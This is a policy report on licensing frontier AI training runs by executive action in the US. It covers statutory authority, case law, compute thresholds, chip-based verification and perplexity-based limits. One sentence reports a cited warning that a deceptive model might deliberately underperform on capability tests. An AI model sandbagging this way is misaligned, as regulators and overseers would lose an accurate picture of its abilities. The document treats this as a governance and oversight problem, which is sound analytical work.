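# Naming a Regulator for Frontier AI Training by Executive Action Before Legislation

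## What is executive designation of a regulator, and what does a licence require?

In an executive designation, a president, minister or cabinet names a body to lead on some matter without a new law. This lead agency coordinates the rest of the government's work on the matter, but the designation alone gives it no power over private parties. A licence is official permission without which an activity is unlawful, and the power to require one normally comes from a legislature. Advances in AI have made it a practical question whether a government can choose an agency to license the largest AI training runs, and give it licensing power, before the legislature has passed a law on the matter.

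A training run uses data to compute an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. For the largest models, this can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Because that level rises over time, a licensing rule needs a more stable criterion. Many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies.

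### Statutes, orders, regulations and guidance

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. In the United States, that means an act of Congress that the president has signed or that Congress has passed over a veto.

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the president's own officials. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, notes that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, and that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, though it is widely accepted that they have this power. An order has legal force only if it draws on a power the president already has from the Constitution or Congress. In domestic matters, that power usually comes from Congress.

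Orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) recounts how George W. Bush created a review process for agencies' guidance in 2007, Barack Obama revoked it, Donald Trump brought back similar requirements in 2019, and Joe Biden revoked those on his first day in office. Congress can make an executive arrangement last longer by approving it afterwards (ratifying it) or by writing it into a statute (codifying it).

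A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power Congress has delegated to it. A valid regulation binds the public and the courts as a statute does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* describes the usual procedure. The agency publishes a proposal that cites its legal authority, and the public comments, typically for at least 30 days. The agency then publishes the final text with its reasons, and the rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days later. An agency with no statute to cite will have trouble at the proposal stage.

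Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or how it intends to use its discretion. Agencies can issue it without that procedure, so it generally isn't legally binding, but firms may follow it anyway. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators think regulated firms face pressure to comply even when the agency never meant its guidance to bind, while others think this concern is overstated. The pressure is easy to understand when the agency also inspects a firm or approves its products. If firms come to wait for official approval that no law requires, that is de facto licensing.

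Agencies get their powers from statutes. Congress creates an agency, lists its functions and funds it. In a 2022 case quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), the Supreme Court called agencies "creatures of statute" that "possess only the authority that Congress has provided." The president appoints and supervises the people who run them and sets their priorities. The president may also delegate a power that Congress gave to the president personally, and later reassign it to a different subordinate. But if Congress gave the power to a particular department, the president cannot transfer it to another department without an act of Congress. Justice Department lawyers have taken the same view.

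Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency by a reorganisation plan, but even that relied on a statute, which let presidents submit such plans subject to a veto in Congress. That statute has since expired.

### Three uses of an executive order

A president can use an order to choose who coordinates the government's work on a new technology. An order can also redirect powers that agencies already hold, for example by telling an agency that funds research to change its grant terms. Or the president can try to forbid private people from doing something without permission. Only this last use is licensing, and US policy on dangerous pathogen research shows why the difference matters.

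Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or easier to transmit. On May 5, 2025, Trump signed an order on such research, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). He gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office, a coordinating role in which it would lead the writing of a new policy. He also directed the agencies that fund biology to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to add new terms to every life-science grant and contract. Under those terms, a violator could lose its current funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. This redirected a power the agencies already had, since a funder can attach conditions to its grants.

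Privately funded laboratories were harder to reach. Trump asked for a strategy to cover them and told officials to address any "gaps in authorities" in a legislative proposal within 180 days. The gap remained more than fourteen months after the order, when the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) acknowledged in a first-page footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop all such research by US entities. The policy says institutions that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and warns that failure to do so may count against them if they later seek federal funds or contracts.

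So this policy does not stop a privately funded laboratory from continuing an experiment that a federally funded scientist must halt at once and report within 24 hours. The administration plainly wanted the research stopped everywhere. It had a coordinator and had made heavy use of its funding power, but it did not claim that an order could make the private experiment unlawful.

The legal reason is in the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general statute on how federal agencies must behave. The Act counts requiring a licence as a "sanction", and it bars agencies from imposing any sanction except within the jurisdiction delegated to them "and as authorized by law". An agency therefore needs a law behind it to require a company to get permission. Calling the permission a registration or a certificate does not avoid this, because the Act defines "license" to include any agency permit, certificate,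 approval, registration, charter "or other form of permission".

However, an existing power may itself be a licensing power. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement extended to access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs an export licence for a stated transaction. Such letters come from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses).

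This was licensing in the full sense, though Congress had passed no new law about AI models. Rep. Liccardo's office, in its *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the source of the department's authority. An executive can therefore license without new legislation if an existing statute contains a prohibition broad enough to cover the conduct. For AI training, the dispute is largely about whether such a statute exists.

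### What a working licensing regime needs

A regime that can stop an unlicensed training run has six parts. An executive acting alone can usually name the decision-maker, draft the criteria, find some of the staff and set up an internal appeal. It usually cannot impose the prohibition or set the penalty, and it depends on the legislature for money.

1. A prohibition makes the activity unlawful without permission. Without it the regulator has nothing to grant, because a company that never applies has done nothing wrong. It has to come from a statute, or from a regulation under one.

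2. A decision-maker receives applications and says yes or no. The head of a department can often create an office for this. The Secretary of Labor once set up a board to decide whistleblower appeals although no statute mentioned such a board, and a federal appeals court upheld it, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. But the board exercised powers that the Secretary already held. A new AI office could do no more than its parent department could.

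3. Criteria tell applicants what they must show. Officials can write these early, and have begun to. In Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he ordered a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. Under it the director of the National Security Agency decides which of them count as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose capabilities pass a classified threshold. Criteria of this kind can guide a voluntary scheme straight away. To bind a developer they need a statute underneath.

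4. A penalty makes refusal costly. Fines and prison terms come from legislatures. What the executive can do alone is withhold things it would otherwise give, such as grants and contracts. That is a serious threat to a university biology department and probably a weaker one to an AI developer with ample private capital, though a large government customer still has some hold over its suppliers.

5. Money and staff let the regulator examine what it licenses. A president can shift priorities within existing budgets, but if Congress has appropriated funds to one body for a particular function, the executive generally cannot reassign them to another without Congress's permission. A separate statute, the Antideficiency Act, bars officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated. Trump's orders on AI and on pathogen research both carry the standard proviso that they are "subject to the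 availability of appropriations".

6. A route of appeal protects an applicant against a mistaken or unfair refusal. An agency can often arrange a second look by its own senior officials. Review by a court is for Congress to provide, and in the Administrative Procedure Act it has done so for most final agency actions. The same act obliges an agency to decide an application for a licence required by law within a reasonable time. In most cases the agency must also give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to take the licence away.

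*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a pre-2025 memorandum from the legal research organisation LawAI, reaches a similar overall conclusion. It surveys eleven groups of existing powers and finds that they could not support a comprehensive system for tracking and licensing frontier AI, though several might do part of the job. Some of the detail is now out of date, but the negative answer is more persuasive because the survey was meant to find powers that might work and deliberately included far-fetched ones.

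### Four points at which a government could license AI

"Licensing AI" can mean at least four things, and a power over one of them is not automatically a power over the rest.

A government could require developers to get a licence before they begin training a model. Because the model does not exist yet, the regulator has to judge the planned size of the run, the security of the site, and the tests the developer promises to carry out during training. But it can intervene before anyone can steal the finished model or use it inside the company.

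The regulator could license release, the point at which people outside the company get access. Officials can then test an actual model, which is much easier to assess than a plan. But by then the developer has already paid for training, and any danger from having the model inside the company has already arisen.

It could license export. An export licence governs the movement of a model, or access to it, across a border or to a foreign national inside the country. Legally, it does not restrict domestic training or use by the country's own citizens, but in practice citizens can lose access too. An essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog describes how Anthropic responded to the June 12 letter by removing the models for all users, including Americans. The essay also notes that it is unsettled whether an AI provider "exports" anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Commerce withdrew the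 requirement on June 30, 18 days after the letter, Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Finally, a government could license the developer itself, much as it charters a bank. The permission would then attach to the organisation, its management and its security across all its models, and the regulator could withdraw it for bad conduct that had nothing to do with any single training run. (LawAI divides the field differently, into hardware, creation and dissemination. Licensing chips is a real option too, but it controls an ingredient of AI and not the model or its maker.)

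Most government action in the United States so far concerns release or export. Executive Order 14409 directed officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers may request an assessment while a model is still under development. Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the section on this framework authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. The clause does not change officials' powers under other laws. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed its mandatory export licence.

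The closest the federal government has come to regulating AI training itself was a reporting requirement. Under Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump later rescinded, the Commerce Department used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute, to require companies that were developing the most capable models, or intended to, to report on their training and security. According to LawAI, the requirement was in effect by the end of January 2024. A company that filed its report could train without waiting for a response.

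## What would a licence for an AI training run control?

A licence would require a developer to describe its planned training run to a regulator and get approval before starting, or before continuing past an agreed point. This would add a wait for approval to the reporting that US developers once did under Executive Order 14110. No government has implemented the whole procedure. It exists in proposals, most of them from 2023 onwards, that differ considerably in how much they would require of developers.

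### Notice, and the size of a planned run

A developer has to know before starting a training run whether the rule covers it. Training compute is attractive as a trigger mainly because it meets this need. Heim and Koessler (2024) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies plan their largest runs carefully because they are so expensive, and can therefore estimate the compute before there is a model to test.

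Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. For a language model the usual estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) The 6 is the number of arithmetic steps per parameter per token. The computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which makes two steps. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller costs.

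Take a model with 10¹² parameters (a trillion) and 2 × 10¹³ training tokens. Then C = 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, just over a threshold of 10²⁶. Modest changes to the plan move it across the line:

| Planned run | N (parameters per token) | D (tokens) | C = 6ND | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller dataset | 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
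| Mixture of experts | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

A mixture-of-experts model consists of many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. The one in the table still has a trillion parameters, but each token passes through only a tenth of them, so the compute falls to a tenth.

The smaller dataset is more awkward for a regulator, because cutting the data for a 1.2 × 10²⁶ run by about a sixth would avoid a 10²⁶ threshold and probably produce a model almost as good. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) concludes that a run less than twice the permitted size may not matter much, since a model's prediction error falls at best logarithmically as compute grows. By the same reasoning, a regulator worried about models at 1.2 × 10²⁶ should set the threshold some way below that.

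Whether a developer needs a licence also depends on what counts as training. The EU AI Act counts all the compute that goes into a model before release, including the generation of synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), and presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run, because they thought it impractical to measure every fine-tuned version. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, though it had reached about 14% in one large case. If fine-tuning added 14% for the developer with the smaller dataset, its total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and it would need a licence under the EU's method but not under Heim and Koessler's.

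A run of this size is hard to start by accident. Shavit projects that training a trillion-parameter model would take 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1.47 million days of work for one Nvidia H100, a leading data-centre chip of the time. A cluster of 15,000 H100s would need about 98 days at full speed, and no real cluster runs at full speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would have cost roughly $70 million in 2024, excluding staff and preliminary experiments.

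### Application, conditions and permission to continue

In addition to giving notice of a run, a developer has to use its application to persuade the regulator that it can carry out the run safely. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested that a development licence could require security good enough to prevent theft of the model, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a similar list, and adds that companies should report large data centres and large computing jobs for foreign cloud customers. As an incentive, it suggests making access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part.

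Most licensing regimes apply at the point of sale, as drug approval does. Anderljung and colleagues thought AI might need earlier control because a model could be stolen or used internally before release. They found precedents for approval at the development stage. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

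Nuclear power is perhaps the closest precedent for the timing of a licence, because a reactor's builder needs one permission to construct it and another to operate it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses this example alongside aircraft certification and drug approval. It proposes that the government separately control training a model, releasing its weights (its parameters), and offering access to it over the internet.

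A regulator could also require checks during a long training run. Developers routinely save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and Anderljung and colleagues thought it might be sensible to require safety assessments on some of them. The regulator could make permission to continue depend on the results. If it required tests after every 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the trillion-parameter run would stop three times before the end. If tests at the second stop showed that the model could break into well-defended computer networks, the regulator could require tighter security before the third stage or refuse to allow that stage.

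Heim and Koessler want compute used only to select the models that deserve this attention. Capability tests would then decide which safeguards a developer must keep, and a developer whose model proved harmless could drop them. The EU AI Act leaves room for this by letting a provider above the threshold argue that its model poses no systemic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives compute and capability tests the same roles, and calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

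Later decisions, such as permission to continue, rest on weaker evidence because they depend on tests of what the model can do. A regulator can check a FLOP count fairly easily, but showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder. Heim and Koessler warn that a company, or a deceptive model, might deliberately underperform on the tests.

### Verification through chips and cloud providers

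A dishonest developer could decide not to apply for a licence, or could understate the size of its run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, no existing regime had an independent technical way to check that reported compute was accurate or that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

Shavit designed a way to inspect training runs. Each AI chip would carry tamper-resistant firmware that saved a snapshot of part of the model in its memory at random moments, along with a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would record the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints of each training run in a transcript. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and require the developer to show which transcript had produced them. Governments would also track who owned each chip, so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

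Random inspection works because a large run leaves traces on many chips. Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of catching the trillion-parameter run among 10 million chips worldwide. If the run lasted 30 days, it would occupy about 49,000 H100s, or 0.49% of the total. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so a participating chip has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of holding at least one after a month. A chip picked at random therefore exposes the run with probability q = 0.0049 × 0.95, or about 0.0047. The chance of missing the run after s inspections is (1 − q)ˢ, which falls to 10% at about 490 inspections. Repeating this every month takes roughly 6,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that catching runs of only 10²⁵ FLOP, on faster chips, would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in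 2021.

The logging would have gaps because many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such a job from a training run. Until someone finds one, owners would have to exempt some chips from the logging.

Cloud companies could start sooner because they bill by the chip-hour and already know how much compute each customer uses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, write that a training cluster also looks different from one serving users, which constantly exchanges traffic with the internet. A cloud provider could cut off a customer that passed a set amount of compute without a licence. Sastry and colleagues would have the regulator decide whether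 to allow a training run, because the provider earns more if it goes ahead.

They also describe a stronger mechanism, which they call speculative, in which the chips would not start a large run until several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had each signed it cryptographically. Some nuclear weapons have locks that work this way. This would make an unlicensed run physically difficult as well as illegal, but it would also give each signatory a veto over technical progress. A related idea, a remote off-switch in the chips, would be an obvious target for hackers. Even plain reporting creates a similar risk, since a regulator that knows every developer's plans becomes a very attractive target for spies.

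### What became of the proposals

Shavit's paper appeared in March 2023, and *Frontier AI Regulation*, in which Anderljung and colleagues raised the idea of licensing, followed that July. They thought that licensing the models of that year might burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and wanted governments to invest first in standards and expert staff. The EU and the United States then took up the milder parts of these proposals, but neither adopted a licence to train. The EU wrote model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity duties into the AI Act, and the United States had its short-lived reporting rule.

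Shavit's inspection system is still only a design. Sastry and 18 colleagues offered a menu of options rather than a programme, and disagreed about which were desirable at all. One option, reporting by cloud providers, was included in Biden's order and ended when the order was revoked. Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter has done best, because the EU still has a compute threshold. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but does not have to wait for approval.

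Mark and Scher, writing later, would extend control from models to research. Their second proposal, modelled on the secrecy rules of the Atomic Energy Act, would let government agencies classify AI methods, and a researcher who published a classified method would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information. They reason that better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, so a government that controls only large runs will gradually lose the ability to control such models. They think Congress would have to pass a new law to let agencies carry out either proposal, and that the second would be much harder to reconcile with the constitutional protection of speech.

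Others would ban the largest runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give thresholds. Two, by Miotti and Aguirre, would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP and require licensing or monitoring from 10²⁵. Scher's would prohibit it above 10²⁴ and regulate it from 10²². The trillion-parameter run would need a licence or monitoring under Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals and be illegal under Scher's. The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so the threshold in a licensing rule reflects a political choice about acceptable risk as much as a technical finding.

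### Objections to the compute threshold

Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for risk. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability makes serious harm possible, but each of these relationships is less reliable than the one before. A threshold can fail if any of them doesn't hold, or if developers find ways around how compute is counted.

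A compute threshold can also fall behind the industry. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders estimated that several more were above that level, and none was reported above 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler placed the frontier then between those two figures. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the range would have risen sixteenfold by mid-2026, to between 1.6 × 10²⁶ and 1.6 × 10²⁷, and an ordinary frontier model would now exceed the old US threshold. Nobody can make a firm count for late 2026 from public information, because leading developers increasingly keep their compute figures secret.

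**Falling compute requirements.** Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, an effect that Epoch AI tries to measure with its *Capabilities Index*. If the requirement fell by two thirds in a year, matching the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would take only 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later, well under the threshold. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That estimate concerns the price of getting answers from models, so it does not translate directly into training FLOP, but it suggests how quickly a capability can spread once someone has it.

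The usual reply is that the threshold can move. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its figure, and Heim and Koessler also consider one that adjusts automatically, such as a tenth of the largest run to date. It is less clear which way the threshold should move. Lowering it keeps up with capability but brings in start-ups and universities, while raising it keeps the regulator's attention on a few rich companies but exempts models that would once have needed scrutiny. Under an automatic rule, a developer also could not work out its own legal duties if the size of the largest run were a competitor's trade secret, which it may be.

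For a licence, I think the argument favours a high threshold, which would have to rise as the regulator learned which models are harmless.

**Reinforcement learning and inference.** In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training was reasonable when everything after it used little compute, but it looks weaker now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and that the speed-up roughly coincided with reasoning models and greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. The EU's cumulative count handles this better, at least in principle.

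Training compute counts exclude inference, the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to produce each token, so writing ten times as much reasoning before it answers takes about ten times the compute and may let it solve harder problems. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every current regime bases its duties on training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. A training licence could carry conditions on later use, but the regulator could not tell from the training FLOP count when to revisit them.

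**Distillation.** A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one to give it some of the large model's abilities. Training a small model with 10¹¹ parameters on 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. If the large model had a licence, the regulator could have required its owner to guard against this copying. Such a requirement does not help if the large model is foreign or if anyone can download it.

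A developer might try to avoid needing a licence by training in stages or spreading the work over several sites. Training in stages would work only if the regulator failed to add up the compute used for a model and its predecessors. Spreading the work doesn't change the total FLOP, but it makes the run harder to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what governments could do if dangerous training became possible across many small, unmonitored clusters. They could limit the memory of such clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for the runs. Each of these measures is more intrusive than monitoring a few dozen large data centres.

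### Licensing the developer instead

Several of these problems come from regulating individual training runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating large AI developers instead, with a company's annual spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. Under that trigger, a company could not escape the rules by cutting its dataset or moving compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning, because all of its AI research and development spending would count.

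Regulating the developer seems to better fit how companies now build models, through a continuous series of runs, copies and revisions. But a small company with a much more efficient method could stay below the spending trigger, and a general licence for the firm does not by itself require anyone to approve a particular run. The two approaches could be combined by using a spending rule to decide who needs a licence, and requiring licence holders to give notice of large runs and stop for checks.

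### Perplexity as an alternative measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower is better. Its logarithm is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

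OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's own perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models, which have shown transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expected more such abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. He wanted developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not name a first limit or a date. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman added that the test for passing the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

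Perplexity's advantage over compute is that it accounts for improvements in training methods. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a third of the FLOP, the compute figure drops but the perplexity stays the same.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 1,000, a model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 1.0 per token, while one that divides it into 1,300 scores 0.77 and looks far closer to the limit. Scoring per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

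Perplexity also misses what happens after pre-training, which is one of four weaknesses Pachocki named, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress between them came from later training and reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would miss such progress. The comparison also counts against Heim and Koessler's expectation in 2024 that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations of growth in compute.

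Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection seems to me the most serious for a regulator. A company near the limit could stop improving its base model and use the saved compute for reinforcement learning, which would make the system more capable without changing its score.

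Pachocki was proposing an agreement among companies, and perplexity would only partly suit a licence. Nobody can measure it until training is under way, and a regulator would struggle to check a developer's forecast. Heim and Koessler rejected "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better algorithms, partly for the same reason. The duty to give notice would therefore still have to depend on a FLOP estimate. Inspectors could measure perplexity at a checkpoint, alongside direct tests of what the model can do.

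## What can a US president assign to an agency without Congress?

An agency's power over private companies has to come from Congress, apart from some disputed exceptions in foreign affairs and national security. The Supreme Court stated this rule in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). The Federal Communications Commission wanted to overrule the states on how telephone companies wrote off equipment when calculating local rates, because it thought the states' methods held back national policy. The Court ruled that a good policy reason could not substitute for authority from Congress, which had left local rates to the states. An agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power.

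In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to regulations that rested on an executive order. Lyndon Johnson had ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in hiring, and the Labor Department then wrote rules that let officials disclose the employment reports contractors had to file. Chrysler sued to keep its reports confidential. The Court held that the disclosure rules did not have the force of law, because it could not connect them to a grant of lawmaking power by Congress. The department also relied on the "housekeeping statute", but the Court read that statute as letting department heads make rules only for their departments' internal affairs.

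### Youngstown and Jackson's three categories

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills so that an approaching strike would not shut them down. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected such a power in 1947. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president cannot take over Congress's lawmaking power by issuing an order that works like a statute.

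Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about the matter:

- With Congress's express or implied authorisation, the president is strongest, and can use the presidency's own constitutional powers plus everything Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only the constitutional powers of the office. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", because the two branches may share authority there, or nobody may be sure which of them has it.
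- Against the express or implied will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb". The president can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Justice Jackson placed the steel seizure at the "lowest ebb" of presidential power, where a president acts against the will of Congress. An order to license AI training without a statute would probably start in his "twilight zone," where Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority. That would not help the president much, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate domestic commerce and leaves the president little independent authority over it. Opponents would also argue that the order belongs at the lowest ebb, since Congress has written licensing laws for reactors, radio transmitters and exports but none for computation.

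### Delegation and reorganisation

Section 301 of title 3 of the US Code governs how a president delegates a power that Congress gave to the president personally. The recipient must be the head of a department or agency, or another official there whose appointment requires Senate consent. The delegation must be in writing and published in the Federal Register.

The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models by agreement with developers, does not need Senate confirmation. A president who wanted CAISI to exercise a statutory power would therefore have to delegate it under section 301 to the commerce secretary or another confirmed official, who could then pass it down. Section 301 lets the president delegate only powers that already exist.

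For much of the period from 1932 to 1984, presidents had a broader tool in reorganisation plans, such as the one that created the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the kind of veto that Congress held over these plans. Congress then required both houses to approve a plan, and let the authority lapse at the end of 1984. Reviving the authority in the same form would not let a president create a training licence, because a plan could not give an agency any function that the law did not already expressly authorise.

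### A clearance programme without clear authority

The Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) concerned a system of permissions that officials had built for workers in private industry. William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and general manager of a company that made military equipment. According to an earlier ruling in the case by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court (*Greene v. McElroy*, 1958), he earned $18,000 a year plus bonuses and held a clearance for "secret" information. In April 1953 the Navy secretary wrote to the company's president that Greene's continued access to such information was inconsistent with national security.

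The company's contracts required it to keep people without clearances off its premises, so it dismissed him. He could not find other work as an aeronautical engineer. Officials accused him of Communist associations and sympathies, but at his hearings they withheld much of the evidence and did not let him question the people who supplied it.

Losing access to government secrets in practice barred Greene from working in his profession. The defence secretary had written the programme's rules without explicit authorisation from the president or Congress, but the government argued that two general executive orders on classified information had authorised them. The Supreme Court held that neither order empowered officials to take away Greene's job without letting him confront his accusers. The government also argued that Congress had accepted the programme by paying for part of it. The justices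 refused to infer approval from that funding because the programme restricted people's liberty so much.

*Greene v. McElroy* left open whether a president could authorise such a clearance programme. Dwight Eisenhower explicitly authorised one by order in February 1960, with better hearing rights, and the clearance system continued. In *Cafeteria Workers v. McElroy* (1961), the Supreme Court let a naval commander exclude a cook, Rachel Brawner, from a weapons factory without a hearing. The justices contrasted her case with Greene's, which had involved a private employer on private property.

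An AI developer that trains a model on its own chips is closer to Greene's employer than to the naval factory. If the developer wanted to use a government supercomputer or see classified intelligence about threats to its systems, a president would have much more freedom to set conditions by order.

### Half a century of rules under an executive order

The Council on Environmental Quality is the nearest modern parallel to an AI regulator that gets its powers from an executive order. Congress created this White House body in the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The council's job was to review how agencies complied and advise the president. In 1970 Richard Nixon told it to issue guidelines. In 1977 Jimmy Carter ordered it to issue regulations and ordered agencies to follow them.

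The Council on Environmental Quality's 92 regulations of 1978 replaced about seventy sets of agency rules, and for decades most agencies and courts treated them as binding law. *Administering the National Environmental Policy Act* (Colburn, 2015) concluded that the council's authority came more from the president's constitutional power than from any delegation by Congress, and that judges had nonetheless deferred to it strongly. The council's record is probably the best evidence that a regulator can function for a long time on an executive order alone.

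The D.C. Circuit's *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2024) arose from a dispute about tourist flights over four national parks near San Francisco. Two agencies had approved a plan for the flights and decided that it needed no environmental study because it kept them at the existing level of about 2,548 a year. All three judges found that decision unreasonable because nobody had ever studied the effects of the existing flights, and this finding was enough to decide the case.

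Two of the judges went further and held that the council had never had the power to issue binding regulations, although both sides had assumed it did. They relied on *Youngstown*, *Louisiana* and *Chrysler*. A president can manage officials by order, they reasoned, but these rules went beyond internal management because they also affected private parties, who could sue over whether an agency had followed them.

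Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan thought the court should not have decided the point, because nobody had raised it and the rule merely allowed agencies to skip a study. He added that courts are generally more sensitive to a lack of authority when a rule burdens a private party directly. A training licence would do that, so even the dissent gives little help to defenders of a licence by executive order.

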